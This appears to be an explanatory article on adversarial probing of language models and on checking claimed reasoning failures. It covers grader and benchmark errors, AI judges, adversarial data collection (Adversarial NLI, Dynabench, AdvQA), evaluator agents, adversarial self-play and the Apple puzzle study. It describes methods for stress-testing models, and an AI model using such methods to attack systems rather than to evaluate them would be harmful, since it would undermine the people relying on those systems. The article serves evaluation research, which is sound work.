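# Finding and checking reasoning failures in AI models: expert probing and automated verification

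## What counts as a reasoning failure, and why it must be checked

Adversarial probing is the deliberate search for inputs on which an AI model fails. Researchers use it on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find where their reasoning fails. The searchers are often mathematicians, physicists or programmers, because writing a problem that a current model gets wrong takes some knowledge of a field.

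Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from one another. Many models now write out such steps, in a "chain of thought", before they answer. A reasoning failure is a step that does not follow. But testers usually see only a final answer that differs from the expected one, which can happen for reasons unrelated to the model's reasoning.

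In each round, an expert writes a problem and an answer key, and the model answers the problem. A grader (a person, a simple program or another language model) compares the answer with the key. An answer marked wrong is only a claimed failure until someone reads the problem, the key and the answer and decides what caused the mismatch. The result then goes into a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions for scoring models, or into training, where verdicts on a model's answers become rewards that change its behaviour. A team that skips the check saves time and money, but it may then be scoring or training the model on the team's own mistakes.

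### Model errors, grader errors and benchmark errors

In one invented problem, a bag holds three red marbles and two blue ones, and someone draws two marbles without putting the first one back. The probability that both are red is 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10.

Suppose the question is sound and the key correctly gives 3/10, but the model answers 9/25 because it worked as if the first marble went back into the bag. That is a model error. If the model instead answers 0.3, and a grading program that compares characters marks it wrong because "0.3" is not "3/10", that is a grader error. It is a benchmark error if the writer left out the words about not putting the marble back. The key would still give 3/10, but nobody could fairly call 9/25 wrong, because the question would not specify which calculation to do. A mistake in the key is also a benchmark error.

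A model error and a benchmark error look the same on a score sheet, which might show a key of 3/10, an answer of 9/25 and no credit in either case. Only someone who reads the question can tell them apart. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists sorted rejected answers into these three categories, judging the question and the key before the model's answer. This order makes sense because nobody can fairly judge an answer against a flawed question or key. It also means that a wrong answer to a flawed question counts as a benchmark error.

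A genuine model error is not always a reasoning failure. A model can misremember a melting point, reason correctly from it, and still get the wrong number.

### Right answers from bad steps

The opposite case is harder to notice. The model might write that three of the five marbles are red, which gives 3/5, and that there are two draws, so the answer is half of that, 3/10. The answer matches the key, but the reasoning is invalid. With four red marbles and two blue ones, the same method gives 1/3, while the correct probability is 2/5. A grader that checks only final answers passes the original response, so nobody claims a failure or examines the reasoning.

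In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) therefore treat a correct final answer as necessary but not sufficient for a correct solution. They collected step-by-step solutions to recent olympiad problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and had mathematical experts grade every step. A step that rested on an earlier mistake counted as wrong. The experts rejected 780 of 1,860 steps. Accuracy can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured by step or by whole solution. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct.

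Grading the steps still does not show how the model reached its answer. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a model's explanation may omit factors that biased the answer. A grader can establish whether the written argument is sound, and an unsound argument is a failure whatever happened inside the model.

### Who or what does the checking

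A verifier is any person, program or model that decides whether an answer or a piece of reasoning is correct. Different kinds of verifiers have different costs and make different kinds of mistakes.

Executed code is the easiest kind of check to trust. *RLVE* (2025) builds training environments for language models. Its Sudoku environment takes a complete grid, hides some of the cells, and gives the model the puzzle. Checking the model's answer against the rules of Sudoku is simple and doesn't require a program that can solve the puzzle. But code tests only what its author thought to test, as with the 0.3 above.

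A formal proof checker, or proof assistant, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. Its verdict is exact, but it applies to a theorem that someone has translated from the original claim into a formal language. Zhang and colleagues note that the theorem may not match the claim.

Human experts can judge work that no existing program can check, but they are slow. Pandit and colleagues report that annotating their 1,860 steps took over 500 hours, or about a quarter of an hour per step, even though the annotators had the official solutions. People also make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

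An AI judge is a language model that returns a verdict or a score, and a critic is one that writes out the errors it finds. Both are cheap enough to run on far more work than experts could read, so it is very tempting to use them everywhere. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) uses a language model's confidence score as a weak check and keeps a strong check in reserve. For small Sudoku puzzles, the strong check is a program that compares each move with the unique solution. For mathematics problems, it is another language model, GPT-4o, which is given the answer key, so this check can be no more reliable than the key and GPT-4o's reading of it.

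Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that AI judges were more likely to accept a wrong solution the more it resembled what they would write. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, but gained more from checking those of other model families.

### Is checking easier than solving?

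Much of the case for AI judges rests on the hypothesis that checking is easier than solving. If it isn't, a judge will tend to fail on the same problems as the model it judges. Researchers usually call this difference in difficulty the generation-verification gap, as in *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026).

Some puzzles are plainly harder to solve than to check. Filling in a Sudoku takes search, while checking a full grid takes one pass over the rows, columns and boxes. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives a more extreme example, factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

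Factual questions are less comfortable. To judge whether a compound melts at 80 degrees, a model needs more or less the knowledge it would need to state the melting point, and Lu and colleagues found that verification helped less on knowledge questions than on logic puzzles and school mathematics. (They also say that checking a matrix product offers no shortcut, which goes too far. Freivalds' check, which Zhang and colleagues use as an example, multiplies both sides by a random vector and compares the results, for much less work than the full product. Sometimes checking is hard only until someone finds the trick.)

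Davidson and colleagues did find a gap between verifying facts and producing them. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and the models could recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. After further training on changed versions of the facts, the models produced the new answers but, when asked to verify, confirmed both the new answer and the old. A model in that state, used as a judge, will accept two contradictory answers to the same question.

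For some tasks, checking an answer is harder than producing one. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) observes that writing a program may be straightforward, while showing that it has no security holes can require a full audit. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains more generally that when a question has many right answers, a solver needs only one and can pick an easy one, but a verifier must judge any answer it is given, including borderline cases.

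Mathematical proofs fall somewhere in between. Pandit and colleagues had three models verify their own solutions and found that, on nearly every problem, the share of steps a model judged correctly exceeded the share it had written correctly, which they take as grounds for some optimism. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a verifier that passes every step will agree with the experts on exactly the correct steps, so its score will equal the share the model wrote correctly. The weaker verifiers in their tests came close to passing every step. The averages for GPT-4.1 imply that it passed about 98% of the correct steps and about 86% of the wrong ones.

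People often make checking easy by doing work in advance. Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* gives the examples of an answer key for a competition problem and a good set of test cases for a program, which let anyone check a proposed solution in seconds. But writing the key is still difficult, and people who write hard questions get some of their keys wrong.

### Scoring models and verifiers

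Models rarely give the same answer every time, so a score depends on how many attempts the tester allows and how the tester counts them. Mean@k is the average accuracy over k attempts. Pass@k is the share of questions on which at least one of k attempts is correct, and pass^k is the share on which all k are correct. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right on each of four independent attempts, its expected mean@4 is 80%, its pass@4 is 99.8% and its pass^4 is 41%. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows that with a perfect verifier, pass@k can come close to 100% given enough attempts. Without a verifier to pick out the correct attempt, the user doesn't get this benefit.

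A verifier can pass wrong work (a false acceptance) or mark correct work as wrong (a false rejection, such as a grader error). A false rejection produces a claimed failure, which a later check may overturn, but a false acceptance goes unnoticed unless someone also audits the work that passed.

A verifier's precision in reporting errors is the share of reported errors that are real, and its recall is the share of real errors that it reports. Lu and colleagues instead use "precision" to mean the share of accepted answers that are correct, and the two kinds of precision can differ widely.

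### What happens when only the failures stay

An obvious way to build a hard benchmark is to collect draft questions from experts, run a strong model on them, and keep the ones it fails. Suppose 10 of 100 drafts have a wrong answer key and the model always fails those. If it solves 40% of the 90 sound questions, it fails the other 54, so the team keeps 64 questions, 10 of which are flawed. A better model would fail fewer of the sound questions but still fail all 10 flawed ones, so a larger share of the benchmark would be flawed.

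| Share of sound questions solved | Sound questions kept | Flawed questions kept | Flawed share of the kept set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 54 | 10 | 16% |
| 90% | 9 | 10 | 53% |
| 97% | 2.7 | 10 | 79% |

In general, if a share *f* of the drafts is flawed and the model solves a share *s* of the sound ones, the flawed share of the kept set is *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*)). The writers are equally careful in the top and bottom rows, and only the model differs.

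Assuming that the model always misses a flawed question slightly overstates the flawed share of failures. A model that makes the same mistake as the writer will match the wrong key, and the question won't count as a failure. Grader errors, however, add false failures. A grader that wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers adds fewer than one in the top row but 1.7 in the bottom row, where there are only 2.7 real failures. Stricter filtering also raises the flawed share. If the model has a 40% chance of answering each sound question correctly on each attempt, and the team keeps only questions that it misses four times out of four, about 12 sound questions remain with the 10 flawed ones. The flawed share then rises from 16% to 46%.

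Better drafting helps, but the required accuracy soon becomes unrealistic. To keep the flawed share at 10% with the model that solves 97%, writers could produce only about one bad key in 300 drafts. So the better the model, the more a benchmark built this way depends on someone checking the failures after filtering.

### What happens when errors are rare

The obvious next step is to have an AI do that checking. If a checker catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct solutions, its recall is 90%, but its precision, the share of its flags that are real errors, depends on how many solutions are wrong. If 50 of 1,000 solutions are wrong, it flags 45 of those and 95 correct ones, so 45 of its 140 flags are real errors, a precision of 32%. Its precision would be 90% if 500 of the solutions were wrong and 8% if 10 were.

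In the case with 50 errors, the checker's overall accuracy is 90%, which is lower than the 95% that a checker would score by never flagging anything. Davidson and colleagues account for this in their own measure. When 10% of the candidates are wrong, they count a verifier as useful only if its accuracy exceeds 90%.

The checker is still useful as a filter. Of the 860 solutions it accepts, 855 are correct, so filtering raises the share of correct solutions from 95% to 99.4%. But it is a poor way to find reasoning failures, because two in three of the failures it reports are false alarms.

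One remedy is meta-verification, checking whether the errors a verifier reports are real. Suppose a second checker reviews the 140 flags, with the same error rates as the first and independent mistakes. It confirms about 40 of the real errors and 10 of the false ones, so precision rises to 81% and recall falls to 81%. Zhang and colleagues analyse the general trade-off, in which each additional check makes a false claim less likely to pass but a true claim more likely to be rejected. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because two language models may well share blind spots.

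As models improve, false alarms make up a growing share of the errors that a checker of fixed quality reports. The checker may also catch a smaller share of the real errors. Pandit and colleagues found that errors were easiest to catch in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions, the weakest of their three sets. *Variation in Verification* (2025) used GPT-4o as a fixed verifier and found the largest gains from verification on models of weak to medium strength.

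As a model makes fewer errors, the share of correct solutions that its checker wrongly flags must fall roughly as fast, even if recall stays at 90%. For nine in ten flags to be real errors, the checker can wrongly flag at most 10% of correct solutions when half of all solutions are wrong, about 0.5% when one in 20 is wrong, and 0.1% when one in 100 is wrong.

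## Adversarial NLI and its successors: training on the examples that fooled a model

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid crowdworkers to fool a language model, had other people check each claimed failure, and trained stronger models on the results. The models were far weaker than today's, but the team counted failures before and after the check, so the study still shows how much the check changed the count.

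In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a short passage (the context) and a sentence about it (the hypothesis), then decides whether the hypothesis is definitely correct given the context (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). In one example, the context is a news item about a motorcyclist who hit a lamppost. The hypothesis "The lamppost was stationary" should count as entailment, because lampposts don't normally move, but the model chose neutral.

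### Writers, verifiers and three rounds

Each writer received a context and a target label, wrote a hypothesis to fit the label, and immediately saw the probability the model gave each label. If the model chose the target label, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. If the model chose a different label, the writer explained why it might have gone wrong, and two other people labelled the example. The example counted as a verified failure if both agreed with the writer, or if one did and a third person also agreed. Verifiers could overrule the writer by agreeing on a different label, and the team discarded examples without agreement. Writers earned a bonus only for verified failures.

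After each of the first two rounds, the team trained a new model on the collected examples and asked writers to fool it. Round 1 used BERT, a text model from 2018, and later rounds used groups of RoBERTa models, which were stronger. The third round also added news, fiction, transcripts and how-to articles to the Wikipedia passages used in the first two.

| Round | Examples the model got "wrong" | Examples verified as failures | Share of claims confirmed |
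|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 62% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 49% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 49% |
| All | 18.5% | 9.5% | 51% |

The last column is the ratio of the two before it. Verifiers confirmed only about half of the claimed failures. An unconfirmed claim doesn't always mean that the model was right, because verifiers who overruled the writer may have chosen a third label.

Between rounds 1 and 2, verified failures fell from 18.3 to 8.1 per hundred examples, while unconfirmed ones fell only from 11.4 to 8.5. The model improved much faster than the writers' labels did, so a larger share of the claimed failures was doubtful in round 2.

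Checking by a few non-expert readers removed most of the bad examples. Nie and colleagues had an expert annotate 500 verified development examples from each round, and the expert flagged only 3% to 4% as ambiguous or debatable. Each verified failure took an average of 5.7 tries and nearly five minutes to find.

Not all of these were failures of reasoning in a narrow sense, since 58% of the examples in the same annotation drew on outside knowledge or additional facts, as the lamppost example does. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) later hand-coded all three development sets by type of inference, so that researchers could score models separately on each type.

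### What the training gained

RoBERTa trained on three ordinary NLI datasets scored 32.8% on the combined adversarial test sets, about what guessing would give. Adding the adversarial training data raised this to 53.7%, while accuracy on two ordinary benchmarks, SNLI and MNLI, barely changed. When Nie and colleagues replaced part of the ordinary data with adversarial data and kept the total fixed, accuracy rose from 48% to 73% on round 1 and from 25% to 42% on round 2, so the gain didn't come merely from having more data.

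In a control experiment, a model that saw only the hypothesis scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, close to the 48.9% and 44.4% scored by the full model, which also saw the context. Nie and colleagues take the small gap as a sign of how hard the test sets are. They also point out that RoBERTa trained on the adversarial data alone reached about 86% on MNLI, so the data must teach something useful. But the hypothesis-only model can't be reasoning from the context, so much of the improvement on rounds 2 and 3 may come from habits in how people write hypotheses for each label.

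The team also compared equal amounts of verified failures and unverified examples as training data. The verified failures were much more useful, and in later rounds models trained on the unverified examples did no better than chance. Verifiers saw only the examples that had fooled the model, so the unverified examples were ones it had got right. The comparison therefore can't show whether the verified failures helped more because people had checked them or because they were harder.

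Going by the published counts, verified failures also made up only about 6% of the 162,865 training examples. The model had answered most of the rest correctly, and nobody had checked them.

### Does adversarial writing train better models?

Kiela and colleagues extended the method to various language tasks with Dynabench (2021), a platform where people write examples to fool a live model. Two studies built on it to test whether these examples are better training data than examples people write without trying to fool a model.

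In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions against BERT, against another model called ELECTRA, or with no model. All three groups worked from the same pool of Wikipedia openings, writing five questions on each and highlighting the answers in the text. Workers earned 75 cents for five questions, plus 15 cents for each question the model got wrong, so fooling it every time doubled their pay. The project took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced over 150,000 questions.

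The team built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each from the passages on which someone had fooled BERT. The first held the questions that fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of all the questions the adversarial writers produced, successful or not, and the third came from the writers who had no model. The table gives the percentage of BERT's answers that exactly matched the key after it was retrained on each set. BioASQ, HotpotQA and SQuAD are ordinary test sets, and the last column gives results on an earlier set that people wrote to fool RoBERTa.

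| Training questions | BioASQ | HotpotQA | SQuAD | Written to fool RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 23.5 | 27.2 | 42.6 | 11.0 |
| Random draw from adversarial writers | 30.3 | 37.5 | 51.9 | 12.4 |
| Written with no model | 35.1 | 41.2 | 56.4 | 9.1 |

On nine of twelve outside datasets, models trained on the ordinary questions did significantly better than models trained on the adversarial ones, and on six of those the gap was more than ten points. Adversarial questions helped mainly on other adversarial tests. When the team trained RoBERTa instead of BERT, it scored 6 to 10 points higher on three such tests after training on the questions that had fooled BERT than after training on the ordinary ones.

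This is partly because writers learned to avoid the kinds of questions the model answered well. Among the held-out questions, 148 of those written without a model began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. Training on the questions that fooled BERT therefore gives a model few examples of an ordinary kind of question.

It is more surprising that the random draw beat the successful questions. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that the process of trying to fool a model matters more than succeeding. Flawed questions may also have contributed. Writers earned the bonus whenever the model's answer differed enough from the highlighted one, even if the question was ambiguous. Other workers checked only about 20% of the questions, and the team discarded a writer's work only if at least a fifth of the checked questions were wrong. Keeping the questions that fooled BERT would then raise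 the share of flawed ones, for the reason given in the previous section. This is a conjecture, but it fits the order of the rows.

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tried many more rounds. They returned to NLI, with two labels instead of three, and used only ten passages so that a model could improve quickly. One group of workers wrote hypotheses with no model, another against a fixed model, and a third against a model that the team retrained after every round. Each group produced 550 hypotheses a round for 20 rounds.

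At least three other workers labelled each hypothesis without seeing the writer's label. The team kept a hypothesis only if all three agreed or, after a disagreement, if four out of five did. It kept about 70% of the ordinary hypotheses and 63% of those written to fool the retrained model.

For the test, researchers wrote about 1,000 new examples on the same passages, without a model in the loop. The model trained on ordinary data was ahead for the first four rounds and then levelled off. By round 20, the model trained on data from the retrained-model group scored 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people, and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Adversarial examples cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues still found them better value, because a small number improved the model as much as many ordinary ones.

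### Why the two studies differ

The results conflict less than they seem to, because Wallace and colleagues also found that ordinary data worked better at first, and Kaushik and colleagues ran only one round.

The 20 rounds also produced far more data per passage, roughly 700 examples, while the 11,300 questions that fooled BERT cover 3,412 passages, or about three each. A set that avoids dates and people has large gaps when there are only three questions per passage. Writers who don't have to fool a model probably start to repeat themselves when a passage needs 700 examples, and having to fool one pushes writers towards something new. Wallace and colleagues did find more variety in the adversarial data, and fewer examples whose label a model could guess from the hypothesis alone.

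The tests also measured different things. The 26% reduction in errors is for new sentences about the same ten passages. When Wallace and colleagues tested on two outside NLI datasets, all three kinds of training data gave about the same accuracy as the starting model. Even 20 rounds didn't improve accuracy on those datasets, but they also didn't cause the losses that Kaushik and colleagues saw.

Finally, Wallace and colleagues had other people check every example, and paid the bonus only for examples that passed. Because the two studies differ in all these ways, and in the task, comparing them can't show how much each difference affected the results. Together they suggest that adversarial data can be worth collecting when people check all of it, there is a lot of it, and the model will face similar material. Neither study shows that training on such data improves a model's reasoning in general.

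### Questions that people can still answer

One way to keep out bad questions is to require that people can answer them. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) proposes AdvScore, which gives credit only when skilled people succeed where models fail.

The score uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each person or model has a skill β, and each question has a difficulty θ and a discriminability γ, which measures how strongly success depends on skill. The probability of a correct answer is σ(γ(β − θ)), where σ is the logistic function. If skill equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. For an ambiguous question such as "What is a capital of Georgia?", whose answer could be Atlanta or Tbilisi, γ is close to zero, because more skill doesn't help anyone guess which answer the writer wanted.

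After fitting these numbers to real answers, Sung and colleagues calculate the margin μ for each question. This is the probability that a typical above-average person answers correctly, minus the same probability for a typical above-average model. The full score is

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

where δ measures how much the probabilities of a correct answer vary among the most skilled people, and κ rewards questions that separate strong answerers from weak ones. (κ is 1 minus an exponential of the total information that a question gives about skill. For a positive γ, that total works out to γ itself, so κ = 1 − e^(−γ).)

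The δ term is meant to penalise ambiguous questions, but it penalises them less than it seems to. When γ is near zero, the fitted probability is about 50% for everyone, so δ is near zero too. Most of the penalty comes from the margin, which also disappears when people do no better than models. A wrong answer key usually removes the margin too, because people who answer correctly are marked wrong along with the models. The margin can still mislead if the people share the question writer's mistake.

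Sung and colleagues used the approach to build AdvQA, a set of trivia questions. In early trials, crowdworkers often wrote ambiguous questions, so the team recruited experienced trivia writers, who wrote 399 questions while seeing live predictions from several models. An expert editor filtered the questions, and teams of trivia experts played them against models and objected to any that seemed unfair. This left 182 questions. On one that asked for the president of the country that the second letter of BRICS stands for, people answered Putin, while GPT-4 answered Russia.

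AdvQA scored 0.31, with an average margin of 17 percentage points. TrickMe, an older trivia set, had fallen steeply since 2020 to 0.13. Bamboogle, a set of two-step questions, scored −0.21, so by this measure it had become easier for models than for people. These scores depend on which people answer the questions. Bamboogle's were crowdworkers, one of whom replied "No idea" when asked who directed the highest-grossing film. The newest models in the comparison date from 2024, and AdvQA has probably lost much of its margin since then.

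The requirement is hard to meet for problems at the limit of human knowledge, because few people can answer them. Meeting it is also expensive. Kaushik and colleagues could pay 15 cents for a question that fooled BERT, but *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of some expert-written questions at hundreds or thousands of dollars each. Humanity's Last Exam offered prizes for questions that current models get wrong, and data firms advertise expert-written sets for the same purpose. A buyer would want to know what share of the claimed failures a second expert confirmed, and whether the writers are paid for unconfirmed ones.

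### Letting models look for the failures

Brown and colleagues replace the human writer with a language model, the evaluator agent. The target model first answers an existing multiple-choice test and writes out its reasoning. The agent reads some of the target's right and wrong answers and the reasoning behind them, forms a hypothesis about the target's weaknesses, and writes a new question to test it. In law, for instance, the agent found that GPT-4o-mini had trouble with clauses with several exceptions and conditions. The agent's questions were considerably harder when it could see which answers were wrong.

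An AI judge then checks whether the question is valid, correct and difficult enough, and a separate filter removes questions too similar to earlier ones. The judge rejects between 40% and 70% of the questions in each subject, so the results depend heavily on the judge.

To check the judge, OpenAI's o1, twenty people labelled 20 truthfulness questions, and the majority agreed with o1 on all 20. Perfect agreement on so few questions is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 14%. The labellers agreed with one another only 71% of the time on average. The check used o1, but Brown and colleagues list Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge for both the truthfulness and the legal questions.

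Their forecasting tests depend less on an answer key. If a model gives event A a 60% chance, and B a 50% chance if A happens, it should give both together a 30% chance. If it gives them 20%, its forecasts are inconsistent, whatever happens later. A judge still has to check that the questions fit together in the way the calculation assumes.

Adapting the questions to the models can also make testing more efficient, though the saving so far is modest. *SecProbe* (2026), which generates security tasks for coding agents, needed 244 accepted tasks to reach its target precision, compared with 328 with random generation.

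### Training a model against itself

In self-play, a model improves by competing with a copy of itself or with another model that learns alongside it. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) notes that most self-play work on language models is in code and mathematics, where programs can check answers reliably. Its method trains a generator against a detector of false statements and uses the verdicts of a fixed copy of the detector as rewards.

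*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both the writer and the target, on mathematics problems that the model initially solves four times out of four. In each round, the model writes a correct solution, and only the first 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of it is kept. The same model, acting as a "polluter", rewrites the next tenth or so to include a misleading step. The model must then continue from the damaged solution and reach the right answer. It earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. The polluter gets the opposite reward, so it has to find better corruptions as the model becomes harder to fool.

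Starting from solved problems reverses the selection effect. Problems with wrong answer keys usually drop out, because the model rarely matches a wrong key four times in a row.

At first the model almost never recovers. The training method compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that did better than average, so if every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce. Li and colleagues therefore show the model the clean and damaged passages side by side and ask it to write a short repair. They then train it to produce that repair when it sees only the damaged version.

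They tested four open models with up to 8 billion parameters on school mathematics problems that each model could already solve. GPT-5 wrote the corruptions. Before training, the models recovered from only 12–15% of the corruptions. Self-play without the repairs raised the recovery rate to 34–44%, training with repairs written by GPT-5 raised it to 53–67%, and training with the models' own repairs raised it to 96–99%. Li and colleagues say GPT-5's repairs were often correct but harder for the smaller model to learn from because they were unlike anything it would write. Accuracy on undamaged problems also rose by 4–12 points.

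The models improved much less at correcting their own mistakes. When Li and colleagues showed the trained models their own wrong solutions, the models fixed only 6% to 11% of them, compared with 0.2% to 4% before training. The models had actually failed these problems, so some of the errors probably came from a lack of ability, and practice at repairing solved problems does little to improve that.

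The only check during training is whether the final answer matches the key, which can't show whether the model found the false step. Some separate evidence suggests that the models did learn to find errors. Their scores rose from 12–18% to 87–95% on a test that requires them to locate and explain the first wrong step in a mathematics solution.

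## Simple tasks that models fail: the Apple puzzles and Humanity's First Exam

The crowdworkers and trivia writers in the previous section could disagree about whether an answer was right. There is much less room for disagreement about a puzzle with fixed rules or a question that most people find easy, so claimed failures on these tasks seem more reliable. They can still mislead if the puzzle has no solution, the answer is too long to write out, or the model made a single mistake on something it nearly always gets right.

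### Apple's four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. They wanted an alternative to the usual mathematics tests, whose questions may be in a model's training data. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition, people did better on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, while models did worse. Models would show this pattern if they had been trained on the 2024 questions.

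Puzzles also let a researcher change the size of a problem without changing its rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, a row of red and blue checkers must swap sides. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks, and in River Crossing, the player gets people over a river in a small boat. The model writes out its moves, and a simulator program plays them through to check that each move is legal and that the last one reaches the goal. Shojaee and colleagues took 25 answers per model at each size and allowed most models up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

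Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better while writing less text. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and all the models scored zero on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were far below the token limit. The researchers concluded that these models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

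All of these models are now old, and we can learn little about current models from their scores. The argument over what the zeros meant is more relevant today than the scores are.

### River crossings that nobody can make

In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents share a boat that can't cross empty. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues used a two-person boat for two or three pairs and a three-person boat for more. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs.

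The proof is short. If there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent, so each bank holds complete pairs. The first trip that puts agents on both banks can carry at most three of them, so at most three pairs are then across. Someone has to bring the boat back. If all the agents return, the group is back where it started, so a complete pair has to return instead, which leaves at most two pairs across. The boat has room for only one complete pair, so the maximum number across alternates between three and two until all the remaining agents cross together. The boat holds three, so at most 2 + 3 = 5 pairs can cross.

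On the larger instances, then, no list of moves could pass the simulator. A model that correctly replied that the puzzle was impossible would have scored zero or been dropped from the sample, because Shojaee and colleagues kept only answers in the requested format. Every failure at these sizes is therefore a benchmark error, whatever the model wrote. The error is easy to miss because a zero on an impossible puzzle looks like the end of a decline in accuracy as the puzzles get larger.

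A reply to the paper, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), recommends checking that puzzles are solvable before testing models on them. With six pairs, a program could have checked this in moments, because there are only 8,192 ways to place twelve people and a boat on two banks.

### Writing out 32,767 moves

The Tower of Hanoi always has a solution, but it can be very long. To move the largest disc, the player must first move all the smaller ones out of the way, then move them back on top. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives a minimum of 2^*n* − 1 moves for *n* discs.

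The table compares this with the 64,000-token limit. For illustration, the last column assumes that a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, that its mistakes are independent, and that it never corrects them.

| Discs | Minimum moves | Tokens available per move | Chance of a faultless list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 2,065 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 251 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 63 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 16 | 1.7% |
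| 15 | 32,767 | 2 | practically zero |

With 15 discs, a model has about two tokens per move, which isn't enough to name a disc and two pegs, so we can't learn anything about its reasoning from a failure there. The token limit is a much weaker explanation for failures at eight or ten discs, unless the model has already used most of its tokens on thinking.

The last column also gives reason to doubt that a collapse in accuracy on whole puzzles shows that a model can't solve the longer ones. The chance of success falls from 97% to under 2% between five and twelve discs, although the model's accuracy on each move stays the same. Even a score of zero is consistent with unchanged accuracy on each move. If a model fails ten discs 25 times out of 25, its true success rate could still be as high as about 11%, and a model that gets 99.7% of individual moves right would succeed only about 5% of the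 time.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* similarly argues that solution length is a poor measure of a problem's difficulty. It suggests accepting other forms of answer, which could include a short program that prints the moves. This would test whether a model knows the method without requiring it to carry out every step, but the program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could remember it.

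Much of Shojaee and colleagues' case still holds. The two objections cover River Crossing and the largest Hanoi puzzles, but accuracy collapsed in the other puzzles too. Checker Jumping with *n* checkers of each colour takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. With ten of each colour that is 120 moves, fewer than a seven-disc Hanoi puzzle takes, and the solution fits easily within the limit. They also found that giving the models an explicit algorithm didn't help. This suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the method, which is roughly what the critics say, but it is reasonable to expect a system that reasons to follow a known procedure without losing its place.

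The reply also has weaknesses. Its acknowledgements credit Claude Opus, a language model, with most of the writing, and thank readers for spotting mismatched parentheses in an earlier draft. That error is minor, and anyone can check the important claim, about the river crossings, without trusting the writer. A more serious problem is the reply's conclusion that the results show models have some awareness of their own context limits. The drop in tokens could occur because models expect to run out of room, or because they can't work out how to continue.

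The simulator could settle part of the dispute because it identifies where each list went wrong. A list that breaks a rule at move 400 contains a false step, so it is a model error and a reasoning failure in the strict sense, while a list of legal moves that stops at the token limit is neither. If the chance of a mistake per move stays the same from seven discs to ten, length explains the falling score. If that chance rises, something else is going wrong. A useful rerun would drop the impossible crossings and report separately how many lists broke a rule and how many were legal but stopped at the token limit.

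### Humanity's First Exam

The Apple puzzles get harder by getting longer, while every question in Google DeepMind's benchmark, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), is short. The benchmark started from widely shared social-media posts of new models getting something elementary wrong. These posts are weak evidence on their own. If a thousand people ask a model a question it answers correctly 99% of the time, about ten of them will see a failure they can post.

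The team sorted these failures and other elementary questions into narrow skills, such as counting objects or following a formatting instruction, and wrote new "seed" questions for each skill. Each seed had to be easy to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and failing it had to look absurd. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

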